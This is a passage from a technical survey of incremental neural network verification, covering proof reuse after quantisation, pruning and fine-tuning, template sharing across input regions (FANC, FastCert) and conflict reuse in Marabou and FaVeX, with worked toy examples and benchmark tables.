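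Olive was faster, but IVAN solved more of the queries that branch and bound from scratch did not solve. Over all 15 networks, IVAN solved 105 of these queries, greedy Olive 78 and balanced Olive 85.

The choice of queries favoured all three incremental methods. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the size of each input region until the old proof had a substantial tree, usually with 100 to 500 nodes. Most trees in IVAN's own experiments were too small for reuse to save much.

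The experiment also included α,β-CROWN, which was at most 2.3 times as fast as the simple baseline and usually about equally fast. The hardware description lists 60 virtual processors and no GPU, so this result is weak evidence of how α,β-CROWN performs in its usual setting. The experiment also does not show how much of Olive's advantage requires an old proof. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) searches from scratch and ranks subproblems by their chance of containing a violation. A comparison with that method would separate the effect of ranking subproblems from the effect of reusing an old proof.

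Larger changes made reuse much slower than searching from scratch. With 7% of the weights set to zero, all three incremental methods took about 14 times as long as a search from scratch on the base CIFAR-10 network and 8 times as long on the deep one. With 12% set to zero, they took about 50 and 33 times as long, respectively. This may be because pruning made many of the queries easy, while reuse still had to start from all the leaves of a large old tree.

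### FANC: stored bounds on a hidden layer

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents FANC, which speeds up an incomplete verifier. FANC is meant for large groups of queries. For example, an attacker who can change any 2 × 2 patch of an MNIST image has 729 possible patches, and each one is a separate input region. FANC saves templates, which are boxes of hidden-layer values for which the verifier has already proved the property. If the values for a new region stay inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

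After a change of weights, FANC does the following:

1. Run the new network on the original image up to the template's layer, and widen the template to include a small box around the result.
2. Bound the remaining layers with the new weights, starting from the widened template. Discard the template if this no longer proves the property.
3. For each input region, bound the layers up to the template. If the result lies inside a remaining template, the property holds for that region.
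4. Otherwise, continue to the output as usual.

The toy network shows why both checks are needed. Let u = x₁ + x₂ and v = −x₁ − x₂ be the values entering its two hidden neurons. One possible template is the box 0 ≤ u ≤ 4.2 and −4.5 ≤ v ≤ 0.4. Everywhere in this box, y is at least −4.6, so the forbidden outputs y ≤ −5 cannot occur. If both inputs lie between 1 and 2, then u lies between 2 and 4 and v between −4 and −2, so the template covers this region.

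If the weight on x₁ in u is raised to 1.2, the range of u becomes 2.2 to 4.4, which is partly outside the template. At the centre of the region, where both inputs are 1.5, the new network gives u = 3.3 and v = −3. Adding a box that extends 1.2 in each direction from this point raises the template's upper limit on u to 4.5. The widened template covers the region again and still proves y ≥ −4.9.

With a weight of 1.5, the same procedure raises the limit on u to 4.95. The template then allows y to fall to −5.35, so FANC discards the template and bounds the region in the usual way. This gives y ≥ −5, which is not enough to prove the property. The input (2, 2) violates the property, but FANC can only report that it found no proof, because its underlying verifier is incomplete.

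Widening is only a guess at where the new values will lie, but the answer is sound because steps 2 and 3 use the new weights. FANC also proves at least as many properties as the verifier alone, since it falls back on that verifier whenever no template fits.

### What FANC gained

The saving depends on how early the template's layer is and how many regions the templates cover. Suppose a network has l layers, the templates are at layer k, and they cover a fraction λ of the regions. If every layer takes equally long, the speedup is

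l / (λk + (1 − λ)l),

without the time needed to create and check the templates. For a network with seven layers, k = 2 and λ = 0.99, this gives 3.4.

Ugare, Singh and Misailovic used DeepZ as the underlying verifier and tested four robustly trained networks. The quantisation tests covered up to five kinds of attack, including patches, rotation and brightening, but the tests with weights set to zero covered only patches. The table gives speedups over DeepZ without templates.

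| Network | Neurons | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit | 50% zero | 70% zero | 90% zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,400 | 2.25–4.13 | 1.57–3.93 | 2.77 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2,456 | 1.28–2.51 | 1.34–1.61 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1,400 | 1.50–1.64 | 1.00–1.14 | 1.55 | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 8,960 | 1.28–1.41 | 1.19–1.28 | 1.44 | 1.41 | 1.31 |

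The median speedup was 1.55 for quantised networks and 1.48 for pruned ones. A good part of this came from widening the templates, which raised the average speedup in the quantisation tests from 1.26 to 1.5.

These figures exclude the time needed to create the templates. The total speedup was between 0.99 and 2.35 for an original network and one quantised version together, and between 1.36 and 1.73 for an original network and nine versions with 10% to 90% of weights set to zero.

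FANC tolerated far more pruning than IVAN and Olive, for which 7% was already too much on the CIFAR-10 networks. The comparison is rough because the networks and queries differ. The FANC experiments removed the smallest weights and, on convolutional networks, left the convolutional layers unchanged. FANC also loses less when reuse fails, because it checks a few templates and then continues as usual. Its worst result on a pruned network was a 3% slowdown.

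To help predict whether the templates will work, one can run both networks on some test images and find the largest relative difference between their values at any layer. On the fully connected MNIST network, the speedup was 2.78 when this difference was 0.10, but only 1.09 when it was 0.16. The convolutional MNIST network still had a speedup of 1.36 at 0.27, so the measure is better for comparing versions of one network than for comparing different networks.

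FANC did not speed up queries in which every pixel can change slightly, the type used to test IVAN and Olive. Too few regions then share each template to make up for the time spent creating it. Users also have to choose the template's layer in advance. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) presents FastCert, which makes this choice automatically for templates shared between input regions and uses no templates if they are unlikely to save time.

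### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network, often with very small steps. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, consider fine-tuned networks in automated driving and reuse the old proof's bounds for every layer. Let S₀ be the input region and S₁ to Sₙ the sets that bound the values after each layer in the old proof. If each layer i of the fine-tuned network maps Sᵢ₋₁ into Sᵢ, and Sₙ contains no forbidden output, the property still holds.

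Each layer's check depends only on two stored sets and that layer's new weights, so different workers can check different layers in parallel. The stored sets are usually larger than necessary because the original solver approximated them, and an exact check of a single layer can use this slack. In the best case, Cheng and Yan needed 0.16% of the original solving time, a 625-fold speedup. But according to Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, the method covers only fully connected layers at the end of a network.

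Differential verification analyzes the difference between two networks' outputs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* applies it to networks that were pruned and then trained further, aiming to prove that the new network behaves like the old one. A bound on the difference can carry a property over if the old proof left enough margin. In the toy network, raising the weight on x₁ from 1 to 1.4 changes y by at most 0.8, because |x₁| ≤ 2 and a ReLU never enlarges a difference. The old proof gave y ≥ −4, so the new network satisfies y ≥ −4.8. This proves the property without a split, whereas IVAN's approach needed an extra split at this weight.

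Another approach is to restrict training so that the proof still holds. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) attaches a certificate to each verified property and penalises weight changes that the certificates do not allow. The penalty makes such changes less likely but does not rule them out, so an engineer would still have to check the final weights against the certificates.

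Some systems may have to repeat verification while running. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) presents algorithms for verifying networks whose inputs or weights change over time. They combine bounding with splitting and use the similarity between successive queries to save computation.

### Residual reasoning

A solver can also save time by verifying a smaller network first. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, build on a method that merges neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the forbidden condition is an output above 14, an UNSAT answer for the smaller network also holds for the original.

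A SAT answer for the merged network may not hold for the original. In the paper's example, the input (0, 1) gives 16 in the merged network but only 9 in the original, so it is not a real violation. The solver then separates some of the merged neurons and tries again on the larger network. Earlier versions of this method started each new search from scratch, but residual reasoning keeps some of the findings from previous searches.

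Suppose the solver has proved that the merged network has no violation when the merged neuron m is active. It then separates m into two neurons, r and s. Elboher and colleagues show that the new network can't have a violation with r and s both active:

1. Suppose some input x did violate the property in this way.
2. The new network's output is never above the merged network's, so x would also violate the property in the merged network.
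3. The layers before m are the same in both networks. In the example, m also computes the same weighted sum as r, so m would be active.
4. This contradicts the earlier finding.

The solver stores the result as "r is inactive or s is inactive". If it later explores a branch where r is active, it can fix s as inactive without a split.

The argument depends on how the new network was made. Quantisation can raise an output as well as lower it, so step 2 could fail and the stored result would not be safe to use. The solver must also be changed to record the branches it closes and use the stored results in the next search. Elboher and colleagues added the method to Marabou, tested it on ACAS Xu and describe the results as promising.

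### How much survives each kind of change

The table orders common changes roughly by how much of an old proof remains useful. The size of a change can matter more than its type. For example, brief fine-tuning may alter a network less than 8-bit quantisation does.

| Change | What remains useful | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | splits, search order and templates | measured with IVAN, Olive and FANC |
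| Setting weights to zero | the same, up to a limit that varies between networks and methods | measured with Olive and FANC |
| Fine-tuning | layer-by-layer bounds, and probably splits if the steps are small | measured for bounds, argued for splits |
| Removing neurons | splits on inputs and on the remaining neurons | argued |
| Retraining from scratch | splits on inputs | argued |

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* defines incremental verification as verifying networks with the same architecture and similar weights. Removing neurons changes the architecture. The solver can't apply a stored split on a neuron that no longer exists, and a template for that neuron's layer has one value too many. If the remaining neurons are renumbered, the solver could also apply the old split to the wrong one.

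The solver can still save part of the tree by deleting the split on neuron 8 and keeping the subtree below one of its children, as IVAN does when it removes a weak split. It then has to bound the remaining leaves again, and more of them may fail to close than after a small change of weights. FANC and Olive were tested with individual weights set to zero, not with whole neurons removed, so their results don't show how often reusing the subtree would save time.

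Retraining from scratch starts from new random weights, so even if the architecture stays the same, neuron 8 in the new network has no particular connection to neuron 8 in the old one. Reusing the old proof's split on neuron 8 is still sound, but there is no reason to expect it to help.

A template can fail to carry over even between two networks that compute the same function. Swapping the two hidden neurons of the toy network leaves every output unchanged. But for inputs between 1 and 2, the value entering the first neuron now lies between −4 and −2, while the original template requires it to be at least 0. The solver must also swap the template's two ranges for it to cover the region. A layer with 256 neurons has 256! possible orders, and after retraining there may be no order in which the neurons match.

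Splits on input ranges don't have this problem, because the inputs keep their meaning. A solver could reuse an old division of the ACAS Xu input region on a retrained network, although the new network may need finer divisions in different places.

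## Sharing a proof between input regions of one network

FANC adapted its templates from a method for a single, unchanged network, where the queries have the same forbidden outputs but different input regions. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) call this method proof sharing in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*. It works because quite different input regions can lead to overlapping sets of values in a hidden layer.

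For example, one attacker might change every pixel of an MNIST image by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, while another might change only the four pixels of a 2 × 2 patch, by any amount. Neither input region contains the other. But on a small, robustly trained network, Fischer and colleagues found that the bounds for the patch change lay inside the bounds for the all-pixel change for 61% of patches after one layer and 83% after five. They tested two patches on each of 1,000 images for which the verifier could prove robustness to the all-pixel change.

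They suggest two reasons for this. Bounds become looser at every layer, so the stored set grows and is more likely to contain other sets. The network also discards details as it classifies an image, so similar images produce increasingly similar values in later layers.

### A containment test with two neurons

The verifier uses templates as FANC does. It computes bounds for each new region up to layer k and skips the remaining layers if the result lies inside a template. Because the weights haven't changed, it doesn't have to adjust or recheck the templates first.

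A match proves the property because every input in the region produces a layer-k value inside the template, and the remaining layers map every value in the template to an allowed output.

Take an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5, and the network

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = 1.5 + a − 2b

with the forbidden condition y ≤ 0.

| Input region | Range of a | Range of b | Result |
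|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0 to 0.6 | y ≥ 0.7, stored as a template |
| x₁ between 0 and 1, x₂ = 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | inside the template |
| Both pixels between 0.5 and 0.9 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.4 | outside the template |

In the second row, x₁ goes beyond the limits of the first region, but changing one pixel by 0.5 affects the sum less than changing both by 0.3, so the verifier can stop at the hidden layer. In the third row, the value of a can be too large for the template, so the verifier continues to the output and computes y ≥ 1.7.

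### Building and enlarging a template

A larger template matches more regions but is harder to prove. Fischer and colleagues first use binary search to find the largest change to all pixels for which the verifier can prove the property. They enclose the resulting layer-k values in a box. Since the box also contains values outside the original set, the proof may fail for it, so they use a second binary search to find the largest scale at which the verifier can still prove the property from the box.

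In the example, the template is centred on a = 1 and b = 0.3. Enlarging it by a factor of 1.5 gives a range of 0.1 to 1.9 for a and −0.15 to 0.75 for b. The lower bound on y is then 0.1, so the template still proves the property, and it now covers the region in the third row. With a factor of 1.6, the bound falls to −0.02 and the proof fails.

The binary search may miss the largest template because the underlying verifier, DeepZ, can prove a property for a large region but fail on a smaller one. This may reduce the number of matches, but it can't make an answer wrong, since the verifier proves each template before using it.

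Testing whether a set is contained in a box takes little computation. DeepZ stores sets as zonotopes, which express each neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables between −1 and 1. The neuron's highest possible value is the constant plus the sum of the weights' absolute values, and its lowest is the constant minus that sum. Once these limits are known, the test needs two comparisons per neuron, or 400 for a layer of 200 neurons.

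Other shapes could fit the hidden-layer values more closely, but testing containment can be much harder. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) notes that the test takes polynomial time if inequalities describe the outer shape, as they do for a box. It is NP-hard if inequalities describe the inner shape and a list of corners describes the outer one. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) gives sufficient linear conditions for containment, so a verifier that used them might miss matches but would never accept a false one.

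### Early or late layers

A match at an early layer saves more work, but matches are more common at later layers. The table shows this for 2 × 2 patches on two networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, using one template per image. The limit is the speedup Fischer and colleagues calculated for a match rate of 100%.

| Template layer | MNIST matched | MNIST limit | MNIST speedup | CIFAR-10 matched | CIFAR-10 speedup |
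|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 3.75 | 1.08 | 0.1% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 85.6% | 2.51 | 1.83 | 27.1% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 1.92 | 1.72 | 33.7% | 1.41 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 1.56 | 1.49 | 34.4% | 1.32 |

The second layer was best for MNIST and the third for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 match rate could not have been much higher, because the verifier proved only 42% of the patches. Almost no patches matched at the first CIFAR-10 layer, yet the speedup there was 1.10, so something other than skipped layers must have contributed to the CIFAR-10 speedups.

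### The break-even condition

Whether proof sharing saves time depends on five quantities besides the number of queries, r:

- P is the time to bound one region through the first k layers.
- C is the time for one region's containment tests.
- R is the time to bound the remaining layers.
- ρ is the match rate, the fraction of regions that fit inside a template.
- G is the time to build all the templates.

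Without templates, the total time is r(P + R). With them, it is

G + r(P + C + (1 − ρ)R),

because only the unmatched regions go through the remaining layers. The second total is smaller when

ρ > (C + G/r) / R.

P cancels out because every region goes through the first layers either way. Moving the template to a later layer makes R smaller, so the match rate has to be higher to break even.

For the second layer of the MNIST network, the published ratios imply that P is about 0.99 milliseconds, C is 0.07, R is 1.89 and G is 59. With 729 patches per image, G/r is 0.08 milliseconds and the break-even match rate is 8%. The actual match rate was 85.6%, for which the formula predicts 1.03 seconds per image, compared with 2.10 without templates. The measured time with templates was 1.15 seconds.

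If only 0.5% of the patches matched and the other values stayed the same, the total would be 2.2 seconds, about 5% longer than without templates. Sharing can also slow verification when there are too few queries. With 20 patches, building the template would take almost 3 milliseconds per patch, more than a match saves, so verification would be slower even if every patch matched. At a match rate of 85.6%, at least 39 patches are needed to make up for the time that templates add.

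### Patches and rotations

In the main patch experiment, Fischer and colleagues put templates at the second and third layers and used 100 test images per dataset. They had trained all four networks to resist patches. To prove an image robust, the verifier has to prove the property for every patch position.

| Network | Images proved | Patches matched | Without sharing (s) | With sharing (s) | Speedup |
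|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 × 200 neurons | 81% | 94.1% | 2.10 | 1.10 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 9 × 500 neurons | 66% | 93.0% | 2.70 | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 200 neurons | 29% | 33.7% | 3.28 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 × 500 neurons | 28% | 34.2% | 5.48 | 4.48 | 1.2 |

The times are averages per image and include building the templates. More templates did not help. On the smaller MNIST network, using four templates, one for each quarter of the image, raised the match rate only from 94.1% to 95.0% and increased the time from 1.11 to 3.49 seconds, longer than the 2.14 seconds without sharing.

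The geometric tests combined rotation by up to 2 degrees with small changes in contrast and brightness. The verifier can only approximate these changes, and the approximation is too loose over a wide range, so it divides the range into smaller regions. The table shows the results for the smaller MNIST network, with the numbers of regions that Das and colleagues report.

| Regions per image | Images proved | Regions matched | Without sharing (s) | With sharing (s) | Speedup |
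|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 73% | 73.1% | 3.06 | 1.87 | 1.6 |
| 216 | 91% | 91.0% | 9.29 | 3.81 | 2.4 |
| 512 | 93% | 94.2% | 20.64 | 7.48 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 94.9% | 38.50 | 13.38 | 2.9 |

Finer divisions produce smaller regions, which fit inside the template more often, and they spread the work of creating the template over more queries. They also let the verifier prove more images, but they increase the running time. With 1,000 regions instead of 512, the verifier proved two more images out of 100 and took nearly twice as long, with or without sharing.

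Extra templates did help with rotations of up to 40 degrees, which Fischer and colleagues divided into 200 regions. One template matched 38.0% of the regions and reduced the time from 11.79 to 9.15 seconds. Three templates, centred on different angles, matched 58.5% and reduced it to 8.34 seconds.

### Why some networks have few matches

Das and colleagues explain low match rates by looking at which neurons are unstable. If a region leaves a neuron unstable, any template that contains the region's values must leave it unstable too. Suppose 100 regions each leave two of a layer's 200 neurons unstable. If all the regions share the same two, one template for all of them needs only two unstable neurons. If no two regions share an unstable neuron, the template must leave all 200 unstable, and its bounds will probably be too loose to prove anything.

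To measure this, Das and colleagues count jointly stable neurons, those that are stable in at least a chosen share of the queries. On 12 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, match rates were usually higher where more neurons were jointly stable. Networks trained to give provable guarantees generally had higher match rates than those with ordinary training or adversarial training, which uses examples of successful attacks but gives no guarantee. In the early layers of two CIFAR-10 networks, however, few queries matched even though many neurons were jointly stable, because a neuron can be stable in every query and still have very different ranges across them.

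FastCert chooses layers using the break-even condition. For each image, it tries one, two and four templates at each promising layer and estimates the match rate from 200 sample queries. It keeps the layers, if any, where the estimate is above the break-even rate.

Das and colleagues tested FastCert on the few-pixel queries generated by CoVerD and its predecessor, Calzone, with up to 75,000 queries per image. They compared it with a fixed policy of one template at each of layers 2 and 3. The table gives some results for Calzone's queries with DeepZ. Speedups are relative to using no templates.

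| Network | Matched, fixed | Matched, FastCert | Speedup, fixed | Speedup, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large, trained against patches | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The choice of layers and templates can matter a lot. In the second row, the fixed policy found almost no matches on a network where FastCert matched 89%. FastCert was faster than the fixed policy in 46 of the 48 combinations of network, query generator and bounding method, and 1.13 times as fast on average over all 48. Where the fixed policy slowed verification down, the average slowdown was 10.1%, compared with 1.6% for FastCert.

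### What a complete verifier could use

All these speedups are for incomplete verifiers. In the two-pixel example, if both pixels can take any value between 0 and 1, the layer-by-layer bound is y ≥ −0.5, which is too loose to prove the property. But y never falls below 0.5, and a complete verifier could prove this by splitting on the phase of b.

A complete verifier could run the containment test before starting its search. A match would prove the query UNSAT without a search. Without a match, the verifier would search as usual, so SAT queries would take slightly longer. The verifier could also use its search to prove larger templates than DeepZ can, but this would increase G.

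Exact solving can also show that an old proof still applies when simple bounds cannot. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* gives an example in which the old proof covers values of a neuron up to 12. For a slightly larger input region, the layer-by-layer bound is 12.4, which exceeds that limit. An exact solver can find that the true maximum is 6.2 by examining only the first two layers.

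*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses a related idea in a complete verifier called BaVerLy. It proves robustness for several images of the same class together, without storing templates. BaVerLy bounds each image's region separately up to a hidden layer, then uses a mixed-integer program to search for a violation from any of the resulting boxes. The program has a 0-or-1 variable for each image, and exactly one must equal 1.

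If the program has no solution, every image in the group is robust. If it has one, the variable that equals 1 identifies the image whose box contains the apparent violation. The violation may not be real, because the box can contain values that no allowed input produces. BaVerLy therefore verifies that image on its own, starting from the first layer and reusing the bounds it has already computed. It then sets the image's variable to 0 and continues with the others.

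BaVerLy runs each original image through the network and groups those that activate similar sets of neurons, because a poor grouping would create many unstable neurons and slow the search. It also learns during the run which group sizes let it prove the most images per second. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying the images one by one. In the best case, it was 4.1 times as fast and cut the total time from 24 hours to 6.

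Sharing a template between different properties is more limited, because each template proves only that certain outputs are impossible. The enlarged template in the two-pixel example rules out y ≤ 0, so it also rules out y ≤ −1, but it doesn't show whether y can exceed 3. Elsaleh and colleagues instead have a complete verifier save conflicts, which it can reuse across related properties of the same network.

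## Reusing learned conflicts across related queries

Some tasks need dozens of queries about one network, each only slightly different from the last. One example is finding the largest safe radius for an image, which is the most that every pixel can change without altering the classification. A binary search tries a radius, then a larger one if the answer is UNSAT or a smaller one if it is SAT.

Dividing an input region also creates related queries. Whenever the solver runs out of time on a region, it splits the region and continues with the smaller parts, as in Split-and-Conquer. A third task is to explain a classification by finding features, such as pixels, whose values guarantee it no matter how the other features change. To find them, a program lets groups of features vary and uses the verifier to check whether the classification can change.

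Elsaleh and colleagues speed up all three tasks by storing conflicts, which are combinations of neuron phases that a solver has proved impossible for a given query.

### When a conflict stays valid

A conflict is a set of neuron phases that no violating input can have all at once. If {neuron 3 active, neuron 8 inactive} is a conflict, some inputs in the region may have both phases, but none of them produces a forbidden output. Whenever the solver closes a subproblem, the phases it fixed to reach that subproblem form a conflict.

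One query refines another if both concern the same network and the first query's input region and forbidden output set lie within those of the second. Every conflict for the wider query is then also a conflict for the narrower one. Any input that violates the narrower query also violates the wider one, because it lies in the wider region and its output is forbidden there too. Its phases are the same in both queries because the network is the same. So if the solver has shown that no input with a given set of phases violates the wider query, no input with those phases violates the narrower one.

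The proof fails if the weights change, since x could then have different phases. A solver therefore can't carry conflicts over to an updated network the way IVAN carries over splits.

Conflicts can't move from a narrower query to a wider one either. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to two pixels, each between −ε and ε, and take the network

a = max(0, d₁ + d₂ − 0.07)
y = 0.02 − a

with the forbidden condition y ≤ 0.

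| Radius ε | Largest d₁ + d₂ | If a is inactive | If a is active | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | y = 0.02, no violation | violation at (0.05, 0.05) | SAT |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | y = 0.02, no violation | no such input | UNSAT |

The conflict {a inactive} holds at radius 0.05, so it also holds at 0.03. At 0.03, {a active} is a conflict too, because the sum never reaches 0.07. If the solver reused {a active} at 0.05, it would discard the branch that contains the violation. The two conflicts together would rule out both phases of a, so the solver would wrongly answer UNSAT.

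A binary search can raise or lower the radius, so the solver has to check which query each conflict came from. If the safe radius is between 0.01 and 0.09, the search might try 0.05 (SAT), then 0.03 (UNSAT), then 0.04. The query at 0.04 can use the conflicts from 0.05 but not those from 0.03.

If a query is UNSAT, all its refinements are also UNSAT and need no search. The solver therefore reuses conflicts only from queries that were SAT or timed out. These searches stopped early, so their conflicts cover only the branches the solver had already closed.

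### Closing a subproblem or forcing a phase

Elsaleh and colleagues added CaDiCaL, a Boolean satisfiability solver, to Marabou. At the start of each query, CaDiCaL loads the conflicts that the query can inherit and turns each into an "or" clause. For example, {1 active, 2 active} becomes "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is inactive".

Suppose an earlier search at a larger radius found two conflicts:

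- {1 active, 2 active}
- {1 active, 2 inactive, 3 active}

The new search splits on neuron 1 and bounds the subproblem where it is active. If the bounds don't close this subproblem, Marabou sends CaDiCaL all the phases settled so far. Since neuron 1 is active, the first conflict forces neuron 2 to be inactive, and the second conflict then forces neuron 3 to be inactive. Marabou adds both phases as constraints, which can tighten the bounds, and doesn't have to split on either neuron.

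If the earlier search had also found the conflict {1 active, 2 inactive, 3 inactive}, neither phase would be possible for neuron 3. CaDiCaL would report a contradiction, and Marabou would close the subproblem without splitting it further.

Marabou sends CaDiCaL both the phases it settled by bounding and those it chose by splitting, so a conflict can help even if the new search splits on neurons in a different order. The conflict saves Marabou from searching the subtree below a subproblem, but not from bounding the subproblem itself, which Marabou does before it calls CaDiCaL.

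### Results on three tasks

Elsaleh and colleagues compared Marabou with and without conflict reuse. The table shows average times, sizes and counts per task. An inference means that CaDiCaL closed a subproblem or forced a phase.

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts recorded | Inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe radius | 315.6 s, 160 of 1,000 solved | 233.5 s, 185 of 1,000 solved | 107.4 | 8.2 |
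| Input splitting | 84.1 s, 489 of 491 solved | 43.9 s, 491 of 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Sufficient features | 848.5 features | 844.2 features | 92.1 | 2.3 |

The safe-radius experiment used an MNIST classifier with 512 neurons and searched for the radius to within 0.001. The speedup was 1.35, but both methods left more than 800 of the 1,000 inputs unsolved.

The average times probably cover only inputs that at least one method solved. If so, the speedup depends partly on how Elsaleh and colleagues counted timeouts, which they don't explain. The averages can't cover all 1,000 inputs with each unsolved one counted at a common time limit. With 815 unsolved inputs, an average of 233.5 seconds would imply a limit of at most 287 seconds, but the other method's average is 315.6 seconds, and an average can't exceed the limit.

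The input-splitting queries came from training a certificate, a network meant to prove that a docking controller brings a spacecraft to its goal and avoids unsafe states. Training alternates with verification, and each violation the verifier finds becomes new training data. This produced 680 queries. Elsaleh and colleagues excluded 189 that Marabou solved without splitting, because conflict reuse could not help with them. The time limit was 5 seconds for the first attempt at each query, increased by half with each further split, and was 1,200 seconds for the whole query.

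The speedup on the other 491 queries was 1.92. Each excluded query took at most 5 seconds, and adding 5 seconds for each of them to both totals would reduce the speedup only to 1.88. The two timeouts, at 1,200 seconds each, explain little of the speedup because they add only about 5 seconds to the average without reuse, which is 40 seconds higher than the average with reuse.

Some of the gain may come from another change Elsaleh and colleagues made to Marabou, which lets it add and remove constraints between queries without encoding the network again. They don't say whether the version without conflict reuse had this change, and they didn't test its effect separately.

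The third experiment used a traffic sign classifier. The results cover only the 70 of 1,000 images that produced conflicts in queries that were SAT or timed out. Reuse made the final feature sets just 0.5% smaller. It also helped the program reach small sets sooner, but this advantage appeared only after about 20 seconds. Before that, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead, because recording conflicts takes time.

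Inferences were rare in all three experiments, with one for every 13 conflicts in the safe-radius task, one for every 5 in input splitting and one for every 40 in the feature task. A single inference near the root can still save a lot of time by removing a large subtree. This may explain how fewer than two inferences per query could help halve the time for input splitting.

### Storing leaves when queries get wider

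The search for sufficient features can also widen the input region from one query to the next. FaVeX, the program that De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban present in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2026), usually lets one more feature vary after each successful proof. Conflicts from the last query may no longer hold in the wider region.

FaVeX instead stores the leaves of the last search tree and starts the next search from them, which is a simplified version of IVAN's method. In one example with nine features, the proof has three leaves when six features can vary. The next query lets a seventh vary, and its search starts from those three leaves. As in IVAN, the answer is sound because the solver recomputes the bounds for every leaf.

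| Next query | Stored conflicts | Stored leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower region | valid without a new check | solver must bound them again |
| Wider region | may be false | solver must bound them again |

De Palma and colleagues measured the effect of storing leaves separately from FaVeX's other techniques. The table gives average times per image.

| Network | Dataset | Images | Without stored leaves (s) | With stored leaves (s) |
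|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 neurons | traffic signs | 100 | 476.6 | 275.5 |
| Fully connected, 100 neurons | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 197.6 | 110.9 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | MNIST | 10 | 1,026.7 | 1,040.8 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,367.3 | 1,374.4 |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | MNIST | 3 | 9,165.1 | 9,116.1 |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 8,284.1 | 8,231.0 |

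Storing leaves gave speedups of 1.7x and 1.8x on the small networks but changed the times on the convolutional networks by less than 2%. The convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 images have about 25,000 and 230,000 neurons. De Palma and colleagues think that with so many neurons, a split that helps with one query is unlikely to help with the next. Storing too many leaves can also slow the search. On the three-layer MNIST network, the full version of FaVeX took 613 seconds when it kept at most 25 leaves and 786 seconds with no limit.

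These tests ran on a GPU with α,β-CROWN's bounding method, and the solver processed up to 2,000 subproblems at once. So they are some evidence that tree reuse can help a GPU-based verifier on small networks, although the network stayed the same between queries.

FaVeX gained more on the small networks from reusing failed searches for a violation. It starts the new search from the input that came closest to changing the classification in the previous query, then varies only the newly freed features. On the traffic signs, this reduced the average time from 275.5 to 55.4 seconds. Reusing a failed search can't cause a false SAT answer, because FaVeX checks any violation it finds by running the network on it.

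### Making conflicts shorter

Elsaleh and colleagues record conflicts without checking whether every phase in them is necessary. A shorter conflict applies to more subproblems. In a network with k neurons, a conflict of m phases rules out 2^(k−m) of the 2^k phase combinations, so removing one unnecessary phase doubles the number of combinations it rules out.

A conflict that lists every split on its path can't help the rest of the search that found it, because every other branch of the tree takes the opposite phase at one of those splits.

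To see the difference, add a neuron c = max(0, x₁ − x₂) to the toy network from the first section, so that y = −a − b + c, and keep the forbidden condition y ≤ −5. Suppose the solver uses layer-by-layer bounds and splits on c first, which doesn't help the proof. In the branch where c is active, it then splits on a and proves y ≥ −4 in both cases. The full paths give the conflicts {c active, a active} and {c active, a inactive}. Neither applies when c is inactive, so the solver must split on a again in that branch.

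But both proofs use only the fact that c is at least zero, which is true in either phase, so the conflicts can be just {a active} and {a inactive}. Together they rule out both phases of a, so the solver can answer UNSAT without examining the other branch.

PICID, which Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built on Marabou, uses proofs of infeasibility to shorten conflicts. When a subproblem's linear constraints have no solution, Marabou can prove this with a list of weights. Multiplying each constraint by its weight and adding the results gives a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. PICID traces the constraints with nonzero weights back to the phases they came from and keeps only those phases in the conflict.

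On the UNSAT ACAS Xu queries that every tested method solved, PICID without parallel workers took 226 seconds on average, compared with 522 seconds for a version of Marabou that produces the same kind of proof. This 2.3-fold speedup is for learning within a single query, not reuse between queries, and it includes the effect of a new rule for choosing splits. On SAT queries the results were mixed, and PICID was slower on one benchmark.

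### What parallel workers can share

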